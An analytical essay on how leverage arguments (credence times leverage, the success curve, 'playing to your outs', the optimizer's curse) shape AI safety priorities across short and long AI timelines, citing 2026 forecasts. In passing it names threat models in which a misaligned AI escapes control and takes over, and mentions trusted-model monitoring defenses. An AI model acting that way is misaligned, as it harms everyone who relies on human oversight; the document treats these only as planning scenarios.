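# How Leverage Arguments Can Distort AI Safety Priorities

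## What a leverage argument is and when it holds

A leverage argument is an argument that people should plan for the scenario in which their work would make the most difference, even if another is more likely. People in AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophes, use such arguments to choose research topics, jobs and grants.

At the end of 2026, a researcher might have to choose between preparing for transformative AI in two years and preparing for it in fifteen. Transformative AI is AI able to change civilisation. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), sets the bar at AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend), has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Two years leaves time to test safeguards on the models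 that companies already have, while fifteen leaves time for a doctorate or for founding a research field, and one person can't do both well.

A person's timelines are their probability distribution over when transformative AI arrives, and people call them short if most of the probability falls within a few years. Ord's timelines are wide, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from three years to a hundred. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt put the chance of fully automatic AI research and development by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, up from 15% shortly before. Greenblatt calls these guesses unstable. Full automation of AI research isn't the same event as transformative AI, but it could plausibly come just before it.

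The researcher also needs a threat model, a step-by-step account of how AI could cause a catastrophe. In one threat model, a misaligned system escapes control and takes over. In another, a handful of people use obedient AI systems to stage a coup. In a third, humans gradually lose influence as institutions need them less. A scenario here means one way the future of AI could go, specific enough to plan for, so it usually includes a rough date and a threat model.

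Planning only for the most likely scenario can leave you unprepared for others that are more likely in total. Ord illustrates this with a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario. Kokotajlo puts 28% on the current US presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after and 24% on everything later. Planning only for the next term, the most likely, means having no plan for the other 65%.

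### Credence times leverage

Credence is how probable a person thinks a scenario is. Leverage is how much good one more unit of work or money would do if that scenario turned out to be real. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, makes the same distinction, defining leverage as the expected impact of a strategy conditional on a timeline and treating the timeline's probability separately. A scenario's decision weight, or how much it should count in a plan, is its credence multiplied by its leverage.

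Most work does something in more than one scenario, so the full rule adds up across all of them. Write p₁ to pₙ for the credences in n scenarios, and L₁(a) to Lₙ(a) for the leverage of an option a in each. Then

value of a = p₁L₁(a) + p₂L₂(a) + … + pₙLₙ(a)

and the best option is the one with the largest total.

Here is the researcher's choice with invented numbers. The researcher assigns 25% credence to the two-year scenario and 75% to the fifteen-year scenario. Each entry is the reduction in the probability of catastrophe from a year of work, in millionths.

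| Option | If two years (25%) | If fifteen years (75%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test safeguards on current models | 16 | 1 | 4 + 0.75 = 4.75 |
| Found a new research field | 0 | 4 | 0 + 3 = 3 |

Testing safeguards is the better choice, even though the two-year scenario it suits is only a third as likely as the other. Well-aimed work does four times as much good in the two-year scenario (16 against 4), which more than offsets the three-to-one odds against it. Multiplying each scenario's credence by the value of its best option gives decision weights of 4 and 3, so the two-year scenario has 57% of the weight. Its credence remains 25%, so a researcher who chooses to test safeguards should still think there is a 75% chance of having prepared for the wrong date.

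Trevor Levin, of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, does this calculation with real estimates in Multiplier's *Timelines to what?*. Instead of credence, he uses "decision importance", the share of what matters in decisions about AI that falls in each period. He starts with Greenblatt's rough split of 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. Levin multiplies the first period's share by 3 for its higher leverage, leaves the middle two unchanged and divides the last by 3. Rescaled to total 100%, the weights become about 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%.

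Levin's test case is a master's degree in public policy that takes up 2027 and 2028, makes its holder 40% more effective in each year afterwards and stops mattering after 2036. On decision importance alone, the degree narrowly wins, with 1.4 × 45 = 63 points up to 2036 against 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 for going straight to a job. On the leverage-adjusted weights, the job scores 87 and the degree about 60. Levin admits the multipliers are quite possibly "totally wrong", since they come from a 2024 internal survey that asked a slightly different question. That matters less for this decision, because the options start out so close that any multiplier above 1.2 on the years before 2029 would reverse the answer. Other decisions will depend much more on the multiplier of 3.

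The same rule can justify a slow project. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real impact, and that the chance of transformative AI within five years is about one in five. Even if the book would be worthless in that case, it keeps about 80% of its expected value. Ord used to think there was no time left to write another book, but now thinks that argument was weaker than it looked.

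### What goes into leverage

People often compare problems by scoring them on importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is the good that solving the whole problem would do. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is how few resources the problem gets now, which determines how large a percentage increase one more unit of resources would be. The product of the three is the good that one more unit would do. Leverage is that product calculated on the assumption that a particular scenario holds.

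A neglected scenario need not be a high-leverage one. Perhaps nobody works on it because nothing would help. Levin argues in *tlevin's Quick takes* (2025) that the neglectedness heuristic often confuses people, and that they would do better to look at the existing projects and ask whether they could improve on them. Michael Dickens replied in a comment that neglectedness is still a strong heuristic. It probably is for a first pass over many causes, but Levin's question is safer for estimating leverage. "Few people work on this" and "there are easy wins left" are largely the same fact, so an estimate that gives a bonus for each counts it twice.

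Leverage is also a marginal quantity, the effect of the next unit of work, but people often estimate the average effect instead. Suppose 1,000 researchers have together cut the probability of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, an average of 0.01 points each. If those gains came from the field doubling five times, from about 30 people to 1,000, with each doubling cutting the probability by 2 points, the next researcher adds only about 0.003 points, less than a third of the average. The average can also underestimate leverage. If a project needs ten people before it produces anything and has nine, the tenth person adds far more than a tenth of the result.

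Which timelines a person should focus on depends on their position. Oscar Delaney, a writer on AI governance, argues in *What timelines to act on* (2026) that people inside frontier AI companies or in key government posts should concentrate on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all agree on how likely each timeline is. The student has no way to act on a two-year scenario.

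Whether a leverage argument holds also depends on what success would be worth. MacAskill and Taylor split the value of preventing an AI takeover into how much the work lowers the risk and how good the future would be without a takeover. A percentage point of risk reduction is worth less if humanity would avoid takeover only to fall under a dictatorship. Comparing scenarios by risk reduction alone ignores this second factor, though how much it changes the case for prioritizing short timelines is disputed.

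### The success curve

Many leverage arguments in AI safety assume that the probability of avoiding catastrophe follows an S-shaped curve as safety progress increases. The curve is nearly flat where failure is almost certain, steep in the middle, and nearly flat again where success is almost certain.

The usual formula for the probability of success is the logistic function, P = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is progress minus the difficulty of the problem. Its slope is P(1 − P), which is 0.25 at even odds, 0.09 at 10% or 90%, and about 0.01 at 1% or 99%. A small amount of progress therefore raises the probability of success roughly 25 times as much at even odds as it does at 1% or 99%.

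Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the idea its name in a fictional dialogue, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017). An investor wants a security expert to help a drone company whose chief doesn't take security seriously. She argues that raising its chance of being secure from 0% to 10% would be worth a lot. The expert answers that effort multiplies the odds rather than adding percentage points. If the odds against the company are 1,000,000 to 1, good advice might improve them fivefold to 200,000 to 1, which still rounds to a 0.0% chance of success. The same fivefold improvement would take a project with a 15% chance to about 47%.

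The curve gives rise to a leverage argument when a person is unsure how hard the problem is. Suppose someone gives 60% to an easy scenario, in which humanity has a 99% chance of success anyway, 30% to a very hard one with a 1% chance, and 10% to one in between with a 50% chance. Multiplying each credence by the curve's slope at that scenario gives the in-between scenario about 74% of the decision weight, even though it is the least likely.

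The direction this pushes a person depends on how likely they think catastrophe is. Someone who thinks it unlikely will find even odds only in scenarios worse than they expect, while someone who thinks it nearly certain will find them in better ones. Delaney applies this to timelines. If the probability of doom is low, most of the danger may be in unusually short timelines. If it is very high, the scenarios worth investing in may be those with long timelines, where there is some hope.

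The peak at even odds rests on the assumption that a unit of work moves x by the same amount in every scenario, but work may go further in some. If a unit moved x three times as far in a scenario with 10% odds, work there would have slightly more leverage than work on the even-odds scenario (0.27 against 0.25). The even-odds scenario would also lose some of its advantage if many people were already working on it, because the next person would have less left to do.

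### Playing to your outs

People in AI safety often describe the pessimist's half of this as "playing to your outs", a phrase from card games. In *Magic: The Gathering*, as in poker, an out is a card that could still win you the game if you drew it. A player who is far behind does better to work out which draws could still win, assume one of them will come, and play so as to be ready for it. Trying to limit the damage instead almost always just delays the loss.

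A card game gives a simple example of the decision-weight rule. Suppose a player has 40 cards left in the deck and will lose next turn unless they draw one of two outs. Their credence in drawing an out is 5%. In the other 95% of cases, nothing they do changes the result, so leverage there is zero and the 5% case gets all the weight. The player is making an act-as-if assumption, which means planning as though something were true, without believing it likely, because effort is useless otherwise.

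In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), Jeffrey Ladish recommended "play to your outs" to people in AI safety as a more motivating slogan than "death with dignity", which Yudkowsky had just proposed for a humanity he thought almost certainly doomed. People who use Ladish's phrase tend to drop the limits he put on it. He did not mean that people should bet on one clever, unlikely scheme. Outs have to be real, so playing to them might mean spending most of the time looking for them. He did think it legitimate to work on something that any successful plan needs to go right, even if the rest of the plan will probably fail. Yudkowsky's separate worry about such reasoning is that people who allow themselves one convenient improbability go on to allow several.

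Commenters objected that the analogy is weak because a *Magic* player can often list every out in the deck, while nobody can do that for the future of AI. A person who plays to the outs they happen to have thought of may ruin others without noticing. One commenter added that an out can simply be the next few turns going less badly than feared, in which case nearly every way of playing to outs does worse than ordinary good play. This seems right. The card player knows that the chance of winning is exactly 5% when playing to the out and exactly zero otherwise, and the researcher has no such exact figures.

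### The conditions

A leverage argument is good reasoning when the following conditions hold, and each later section examines a way one of them fails. In the researcher's choice between testing safeguards (4.75) and founding a field (3), a small change can be enough to alter the answer.

1. The credences are sound. Testing safeguards stays ahead only while the two-year scenario has a credence above about 16%.

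2. The leverage estimates are sound. If the 16 in the table should have been a 9, the two options tie. An estimate like that one usually comes from a person's own sense of how useful they would be, with no record to check it against.

3. The estimates count other people's effort. Suppose enough other researchers reason the same way that the easy work on safeguards runs out and the 16 falls to 8. The total drops to 2.75, and the next person should found the field.

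4. The plan's effects in the other scenarios are in the sum, including the harmful ones. If testing safeguards did damage in the fifteen-year scenario, scoring −2 there instead of 1, the total would be 2.5. Ord's Forethought essay describes one way for a short-timelines plan to do such damage: people issue warnings that make their whole position look discredited when years pass without the event.

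5. The plan leaves the beliefs alone. A decision weight is already a credence multiplied by leverage. If the researcher starts treating the 57% as the probability of transformative AI in two years, and then multiplies by leverage again, the two-year scenario gets 84% of the weight, with no new evidence about AI at all.

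## Do short timelines give more leverage? The dispute step by step

The researcher choosing between testing safeguards and founding a field assumed that well-aimed work does four times as much good if transformative AI is two years away as it does if transformative AI is fifteen years away. Many people in AI safety assume something similar when they choose a job or a grant. Others dispute this assumption, including some who agree about how likely short timelines are.

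Ryan Greenblatt defends the assumption. In March 2026 Greenblatt endorsed much of Ord's case for broad timelines but held that most people, or at least most of the available talent, should still focus on short ones. This was partly because Greenblatt gave full automation of AI research perhaps a 25% chance within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. Greenblatt also thought short timelines offered more leverage because they were more neglected, riskier and easier to plan for, and expected work aimed at them to stay useful if AI took longer.

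### Neglect and growth

If AI companies fully automate their research by the end of 2027, nearly everyone who ever works on preventing a catastrophe is already doing so. Levin, whose Multiplier post condenses several of Greenblatt's arguments, expects longer timelines to draw in many more people, including world leaders, and to give existing projects time to produce results. MacAskill and Taylor largely agree in their Forethought note. They expect governments and philanthropists to spend more on takeover risk if timelines are longer, and to spend it better, so the world is more likely to manage the risk without help from today's small field.

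Growth in the field also pushes toward more leverage in longer timelines, because it adds to what each person can contribute. MacAskill and Taylor put the historical growth of effective altruism, a movement with close ties to AI safety, at 10–25% a year. At those rates, its resources would multiply by between two and six over the eight years from the end of 2027 to the end of 2035.

Suppose, as a crude way to compare the two effects, that every doubling of total effort brings the same benefit. One more unit of work is then worth half as much in a field twice the size. If the field grows sixfold between 2027 and 2035, a unit of work in 2035 is worth a sixth of what it was in 2027. A senior researcher whose output stays the same has six times as much leverage on the short timeline. A student whose output will grow tenfold has about 1.7 times as much leverage on the long one. Money invested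 at the field's own growth rate has the same leverage on either timeline. Neglect therefore favors short timelines only for people who will improve more slowly than the field grows, and Delaney points out that many people in the field are still junior.

The calculation leaves out the arrival of governments, which would make the long timeline even more crowded. It also leaves out the advantages of having more time. Organizations take years to build, and MacAskill and Taylor expect eight or eighteen more years of science and philosophy to produce better approaches. Researchers have analyzed some threat models, such as AI-enabled coups, in depth only in the last few years, and anyone preparing for 2027 has to work with today's ideas.

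### Risk

Both sides mostly accept that short timelines are more dangerous. The factors that would make timelines short, such as AI quickly improving its own software, also tend to speed up progress afterward. MacAskill and Taylor observe that the most viable defenses against takeover rely on weaker, trusted models to train, monitor and restrain stronger ones, and that these defenses work less well if capabilities jump. They also give a reason short timelines could be safer. Today's models start by learning from human text and pick up a deep understanding of human values from it, while a later kind of AI might learn from scratch, as some game-playing systems do, and be much harder to align.

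More danger doesn't always mean more leverage, because of the success curve. Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% on short timelines and 5% on long ones. The curve's slopes are 0.16 and about 0.05, so the same work raises the chance of success more than three times as much on short timelines. For a pessimist who puts the risks at 95% and 70%, the slopes are about 0.05 and 0.21, so the same work helps more than four times as much on long timelines. Both people think short timelines are riskier, but they should draw opposite conclusions about leverage unless something else about the scenarios makes up for the difference in slope.

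### Predictability and transfer

Planning for an early date is easier because less will have changed. In his Forethought essay, Ord expects the same US president, leading companies and main technologies if transformative AI arrives in 2028. By 2035 there will have been two more presidential elections, a bubble may have burst and ruined some of today's front-runners, and export controls may have pushed China into building its own chip industry. Nine years before Ord was writing, nobody had built a large language model. Greenblatt adds that people think more concretely about the near future and so probably fall into fewer biases.

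This seems the strongest of the leverage premises, at least for research that depends on how AI companies work. Levin observes that people doing research for long timelines have to speculate about circumstances that may be nothing like the present, whereas a master's degree stays useful in many possible futures. Uncertainty about the future therefore reduces the value of some long-term work more than the rest.

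Greenblatt's remaining premise is about transfer. Suppose the best short-timelines option has leverage S if timelines are short, and the best long-timelines option has leverage L if they are long. Each also does some good in the wrong scenario. Let t be the fraction of L that short-timelines work achieves if timelines turn out long, and u the fraction of S that long-timelines work achieves if they turn out short. With credence p in short timelines, short-timelines work is the better choice if

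S/L > (1 − p)/p × (1 − t)/(1 − u)

At 25% credence in short timelines and with no transfer in either direction, work on short timelines needs more than three times the leverage to be the better choice. If it keeps half the value of long-timelines work when timelines are long, it needs only more than one and a half times. If instead the long-timelines work transfers, with u at one half and t at zero, short-timelines work needs more than six times the leverage. Disagreement about transfer can thus matter as much as disagreement about leverage.

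Greenblatt thinks t is usually higher than u in practice. A good reason to believe this is that people who prepare for an early date have time to change plans if it passes. The researcher in the two-scenario example could spend two years entirely on the early scenario and still have thirteen of the fifteen years (87%) for the later one, which has 75% credence. MacAskill and Taylor accept that direct work on short timelines also builds a research community that can later turn to other problems.

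The exception is work that can't wait. Delaney's example is community building, which takes years of sequential work and can't be rushed at the end. Some international agreements may be similar. For someone whose best option is work like this, postponing it by two years noticeably reduces its value, so t is lower than Greenblatt's general claim suggests.

On balance, Delaney finds the case for short timelines a bit stronger. One consideration on the long side is that regulation may have better prospects after the Trump administration, if that administration is unusually unlikely to listen to safety advocates. Delaney suggests that people plan for roughly the 30th percentile of their own distribution, the date by which they think there is a 30% chance of transformative AI. Delaney calls this rule very simplistic, and it gives a date in the early-to-mid 2030s on Ord's distribution but around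 the start of 2029 on the one Ord reproduces from Kokotajlo, which is for a slightly different milestone.

### What a saved future is worth

These premises all concern how much a person can lower the risk. MacAskill and Taylor also consider the value of what would be saved. They estimated it for three scenarios, in which AI companies fully automate AI research at the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the earliest scenario, the front-runner is very likely a current American company, and governments have done little. By 2035 China has a substantial chance of leading, and by 2045 China and the United States are about equally likely to be ahead.

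They assumed that nearly all the expected value of the future lies in reaching something close to the best possible one, and asked how likely that would be if humanity avoided an AI takeover. They broke the answer into five probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it. First, the world has to avoid a concentration of power so extreme that fewer than 20 people control almost everything. Second, it has to avoid other catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic or a war between great powers. Third, enough influence has to go to people with "good-enough" values, meaning values that would lead to a near-best future after careful reflection. Fourth, those people have to avoid locking in their views too early and have to strike bargains with people who hold different ones. The fifth is the probability of a near-best future once all that has gone right. They set it to 1 for every date because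 they had no strong opinion about how it varies.

| Chance of | Taylor: 2027 | Taylor: 2035 | Taylor: 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | MacAskill: 2035 | MacAskill: 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Empowering good-enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
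| Avoiding failures of reflection and bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| **Value of the future, as published** | **0.21** | **0.27** | **0.14** | **0.044** | **0.068** | **0.043** |

Taylor's reasoning for the top row shows why the middle date does best. A country has a decisive strategic advantage when its lead is so large that no rival can resist it. On the 2027 timeline, Taylor gives the US an 85% chance of this advantage and China 10%. Extreme concentration of power follows in 22% of the cases where the US dominates, mostly through a coup, and in about half of those where China does. The total risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.5, or about 24%, which leaves a 76% chance of avoiding that outcome. For 2035, Taylor lowers the chance of a coup in a dominant US to 10%, because progress is slower and institutions have had time to prepare, and raises China's chance of dominance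 to 30%. For 2045, Taylor raises China's chance to 50%, which more than cancels the gain from better-prepared institutions.

Taylor and MacAskill both put 2035 first. The value of the future is 0.27/0.21 = 1.29 times as high in 2035 as in 2027 on Taylor's numbers, and 0.068/0.044 = 1.54 times on MacAskill's. These are break-even ratios, so someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point on the 2035 timeline should prefer to work on 2027 only if they could cut it by more than 1.29 points there on Taylor's numbers, or 1.54 on MacAskill's. The published ratios of 2035 to 2045 are 1.93 for Taylor and 1.58 for MacAskill. However, Taylor's four factors for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, not the 0.14 in the note, which lowers Taylor's ratio to 1.75 but doesn't change the order.

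MacAskill's absolute figures are much lower than Taylor's, mainly because MacAskill doubts that the people in charge will have good-enough values (16% in 2027, against Taylor's 57%). The choice between dates depends only on ratios, so this difference doesn't affect it.

Most of 2035's lead over 2027 comes from the values and reflection rows. The row for extreme concentration of power gives 2035 an advantage of only 5% on Taylor's numbers and 8% on MacAskill's, though worries about somewhat less extreme concentrations also affect the values row. Taylor describes the numbers in both the values and reflection rows as "illegible guesses", and MacAskill feels "particularly un-confident" about reflection. If Taylor had put the chance of avoiding failures of reflection and bargaining in 2035 at 42% instead of 55%, the two scenarios would have tied.

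The authors at first expected longer timelines to have better futures, because short ones seemed so chaotic. They changed their minds partly because they saw how much China's growing influence mattered. They also write that a slightly different model, or the same estimates made on a different day, could easily have ranked short timelines first. They regard the conceptual point as the important one, and I think anyone who uses the ratios of 1.29 and 1.54 should treat them as illustrations of it.

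### Why researchers and funders get different answers

On short timelines, people who already know the field and can begin today are scarcer than money. MacAskill and Taylor doubt that anyone could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety by the end of 2027, since new projects take time to start and new researchers take time to train. They find it plausible that someone who can start now clears the 30–50% bar, and they recommend that such people focus on the early end of a range of timelines from two to ten years.

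Funders are in the opposite position. Later dates give them more time to scale up their spending, and slower progress raises the chance of a period in which human-level AI systems exist and remain under control. Funders could then pay for almost unlimited research by these systems, without having to find and train people. So MacAskill and Taylor advise funders to focus on dates nearer 2035, although both groups want to prevent the same takeover.

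A third group works on making the future better if no takeover happens, for instance by preventing coups or improving public reasoning. The value of that work is the improvement it makes multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover. That chance is probably higher on longer timelines, and the authors can't tell whether the possible improvement is larger or smaller, so they tentatively suggest this group focus on dates like 2045.

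That recommendation depends heavily on the improvement not shrinking much. Suppose the chance of avoiding takeover is 50% on the 2027 timeline and 80% on the 2045 one, which favors 2045 by a factor of 1.6. The AI safety field now has close ties to the leading companies. If China and the US are equally likely to lead in 2045, and the field has next to no influence on a Chinese project, that alone halves its expected influence, which more than cancels the factor of 1.6. Better understanding by 2045 could reverse this result. On these figures, the case for long timelines is weaker for the field than the tentative recommendation might suggest.

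How much the third group matters is also in dispute. On MacAskill's figure for 2027, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × 0.044, or 0.00044 of a near-best future. Raising the value of futures without takeover by one point, from 0.044 to 0.054, is worth 0.005 if the chance of avoiding takeover is 50%, about eleven times as much. On Taylor's figure it is worth a little over twice as much. But raising that value by a point may be far harder than cutting takeover risk by a point, since on MacAskill's figure it means improving the future by nearly a quarter. Greenblatt considers this the best counterargument to focusing on short timelines, but doubts that a large share of the work should go to improving the future and that such work has more leverage later.

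### How much depends on the multiplier

MacAskill and Taylor compare the leverage of different scenarios without saying how likely each scenario is. Levin combines leverage with likelihood, and his result shows how sensitive the conclusion is to the leverage estimate.

He starts from "decision importance" because a date for some AI milestone is a poor deadline. People have probably already made some of the most important decisions. Others will come shortly before or after AI becomes dangerous, and if humanity survives, it will still have to decide what to do with the technology. This is why Greenblatt could give full automation of AI research a 25% chance by September 2028 but put only 15% of decision importance before 2029.

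Levin took his multipliers, 3 for the years before 2029 and 1/3 for those after 2036, from the median answers to a survey about something slightly different. He also thinks the arguments for a bigger gap in leverage between short and long timelines are about as good as those for a smaller one. Halving the effect is therefore a fair test. Changing the multipliers to 1.5 and 2/3 makes Greenblatt's shares of decision importance 22.5, 25, 20 and 26.7, which are rescaled to total 100% in the table below.

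| Leverage multipliers | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| Levin's 3 and 1/3 | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |
| 1.5 and 2/3 | 24% | 27% | 21% | 28% |
| 3 and 1/3, with MacAskill's value of the future | 35% | 30% | 24% | 10% |

With the smaller multipliers, the weights are nearly even, and the years after 2036 have slightly more weight than the other periods. If the early multiplier is m and the late one is 1/m, the years before 2029 have the largest weight only when m is above about 1.67. An opinion survey can't distinguish 1.5 from 3 with any confidence, and someone using a multiplier of 1.5 would spread their effort over all four periods.

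The bottom row adds MacAskill's estimates of what the future is worth, assuming the people surveyed considered only how far they could reduce risk. This means dividing the early multiplier by 1.54 and the late one by 1.58. The adjustment is rough because Levin's periods don't match the three dates in the Forethought note. It shifts weight from the early and late periods to the middle, and the years before 2029 still come first, but by a much smaller margin.

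The shares in Levin's method also describe periods of calendar time, while the multipliers describe scenarios, and no choice of multiplier can fix this mismatch. An important decision could be made in 2028 even if transformative AI doesn't arrive until 2034, and it isn't obvious that such a decision should get the full bonus for short timelines.

### What forecasters believe now

Timeline estimates have moved a great deal in 2026. Ord's median of 2038 dates from early in the year. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, has published regular updates. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August,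 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's timelines had hardly changed.

Then, on November 5, the nonprofit evaluator METR published an inside look at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably causing most of the speed-up.

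Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the overall pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the speed of research labor. Progress comes from more computing power for training as well as from better algorithms, so algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Improving them takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of that increase, or four to nine times. The easiest ideas also run out sooner at the higher pace, so Cotra guesses that labor has now sped up about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

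Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. This means, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the group's most aggressive forecaster, had previously put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. The group estimated that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Less than three months earlier, its most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

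Others changed their estimates less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the baseline. Mowshowitz also thinks they should have made much of this change months earlier. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) suggests a median of perhaps early 2028 for superintelligence.

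| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Early 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038 |
| Greenblatt | March 2026 | Full automation of AI research | 25% in 2.5 years, 50% in 5 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
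| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Under 50% in 2027 |
| Jurkovic | November 2026 | Superintelligence | Median perhaps early 2028 |

The forecasts use different milestones, so part of their spread comes from definitions. Those by Lifland and colleagues and by Jurkovic also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

The update has good support, with one large gap. In a separate report on November 20, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded from tests of public models that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Forecasters have also tended to expect too little. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had underestimated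 it, with only the heads of AI companies slightly too optimistic. The gap is in the Anthropic report. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The report also covers only one company.

### What faster progress does to the leverage question

If evidence like this convinces someone that short timelines are more likely than not, they no longer need a leverage argument to plan for them, because they would be planning for the most likely scenario anyway. Lifland and colleagues are now in this position. The leverage argument still matters to someone with Ord's distribution, or to anyone who thinks METR's report overstates the trend.

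It doesn't follow that leverage on short timelines has gone up, and for many people it has probably gone down. Suppose the researcher in the two-scenario example raises the probability of the two-year scenario from 25% to 50%. Testing safeguards is now worth 8.5 and founding a field is worth 2. But if the early date also moves closer, leaving time for only a fraction of the tests, the 16 in the table has to shrink. If it falls to 3, the two options tie, even though the probability has doubled.

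Jurkovic argues that, with a year or so left, most people in AI safety without technical roles are working on things that won't produce results in time. Jurkovic thinks they should switch to campaigning for a slowdown or pause within 6 to 12 months, at AI companies or with the California government, or in Washington if a much worse incident than any so far occurs. The short deadline rules out most existing work, but it gives no reason to think the remaining options will succeed. METR's measurements can't show whether a company or a state government would agree to a pause in that time. Mowshowitz, who also wants more time, has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027.

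Campaigning for a pause also complicates the arithmetic. The decision-weight rule treats the date of transformative AI as something to estimate, but a successful pause would change the date. The value of a pause comes from making the short scenario less likely and a longer one more likely. A table that shows only how much good a person's work does within each scenario leaves that out.

Part of the new evidence does bear on leverage. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates when AI will fully automate AI research from whether progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. He updates strongly towards early automation and moderately towards the acceleration. A faster takeoff would raise the risk of both AI takeover and human coups, and would leave funders less time to hire controlled AI researchers. For someone who thought catastrophe unlikely, this moves the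 odds of catastrophe on short timelines closer to even, which increases the leverage of working on them. For someone who already thought catastrophe nearly certain, it reduces that leverage further.

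## Why the chosen scenario's leverage is usually overestimated

Levin at least had a survey to support his multiplier of 3, but most people who make a leverage argument rely only on their own judgment. They consider a handful of scenarios, guess how much their work would achieve in each, and plan for the one with the highest guess. That guess is usually too high. The highest of several rough guesses tends to be an overestimate even when the person guessing is unbiased. People also tend to see more leverage in scenarios where their own skills, employer or past work would matter most.

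### Picking the highest of several guesses

Suppose five scenarios all have a true leverage of 1. A researcher estimates each one separately, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard error of 0.5, so about two-thirds of the estimates land between 0.5 and 1.5. The estimates are unbiased, meaning that repeated estimates of any one scenario would average 1. But the researcher plans for the scenario with the highest estimate, and the highest of five averages about 1.58, because the largest of five draws from a bell curve is on average 1.16 standard errors above the mean, and 1.16 × 0.5 = 0.58. The top estimate is too high unless all five fall below 1, which has a 1 in 32 chance. With ten scenarios the top estimate would average 1.77, and with thirty about 2.

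James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. They also simulated a choice among three options to see how the curse weakens as the options' true values move further apart. A simulation error made the overestimates they reported too small, and their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives the right ones.

| Gap between neighboring options, in standard errors | Average overestimate of the chosen option, in standard errors | Chance of choosing the best option |
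|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

When the gap between the options is one standard error, people choose the best one almost three times out of four, but on average they still expect about half a standard error more than they get.

If every estimate is equally rough, the curse doesn't change which scenario on the list is the best bet. It does matter when a person compares the winner with something off the list, such as a job whose value they know well, or when the winner's lead is small. Testing safeguards has an estimated leverage of 16 in the two-year scenario. If that is a 58% overestimate, the true figure is about 10, just above the 9 at which it would tie with founding a field.

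The curse does more damage when some estimates are rougher than others. A commenter on Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) illustrated this with a game involving ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with a count. One label is exact and reads 50. Each of the other nine shows the true count plus the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, which gave 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. All nine of those boxes hold 45 coins, so a player who trusts the labels picks the box marked 60 and gets 45 coins instead of 50.

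The curse favors the scenarios people understand least. Suppose all five scenarios still have a true leverage of 1, but the estimates for four have a standard error of 0.2 and the estimate for the fifth, which nobody understands well, has a standard error of 1. The fifth comes out on top about 42% of the time instead of 20%, and when it does, its estimate averages about 1.9. If Greenblatt is right that the near future is easier to plan for, the least understood scenario will often be a distant one or a newly proposed threat model, so the curse does not always push toward short timelines.

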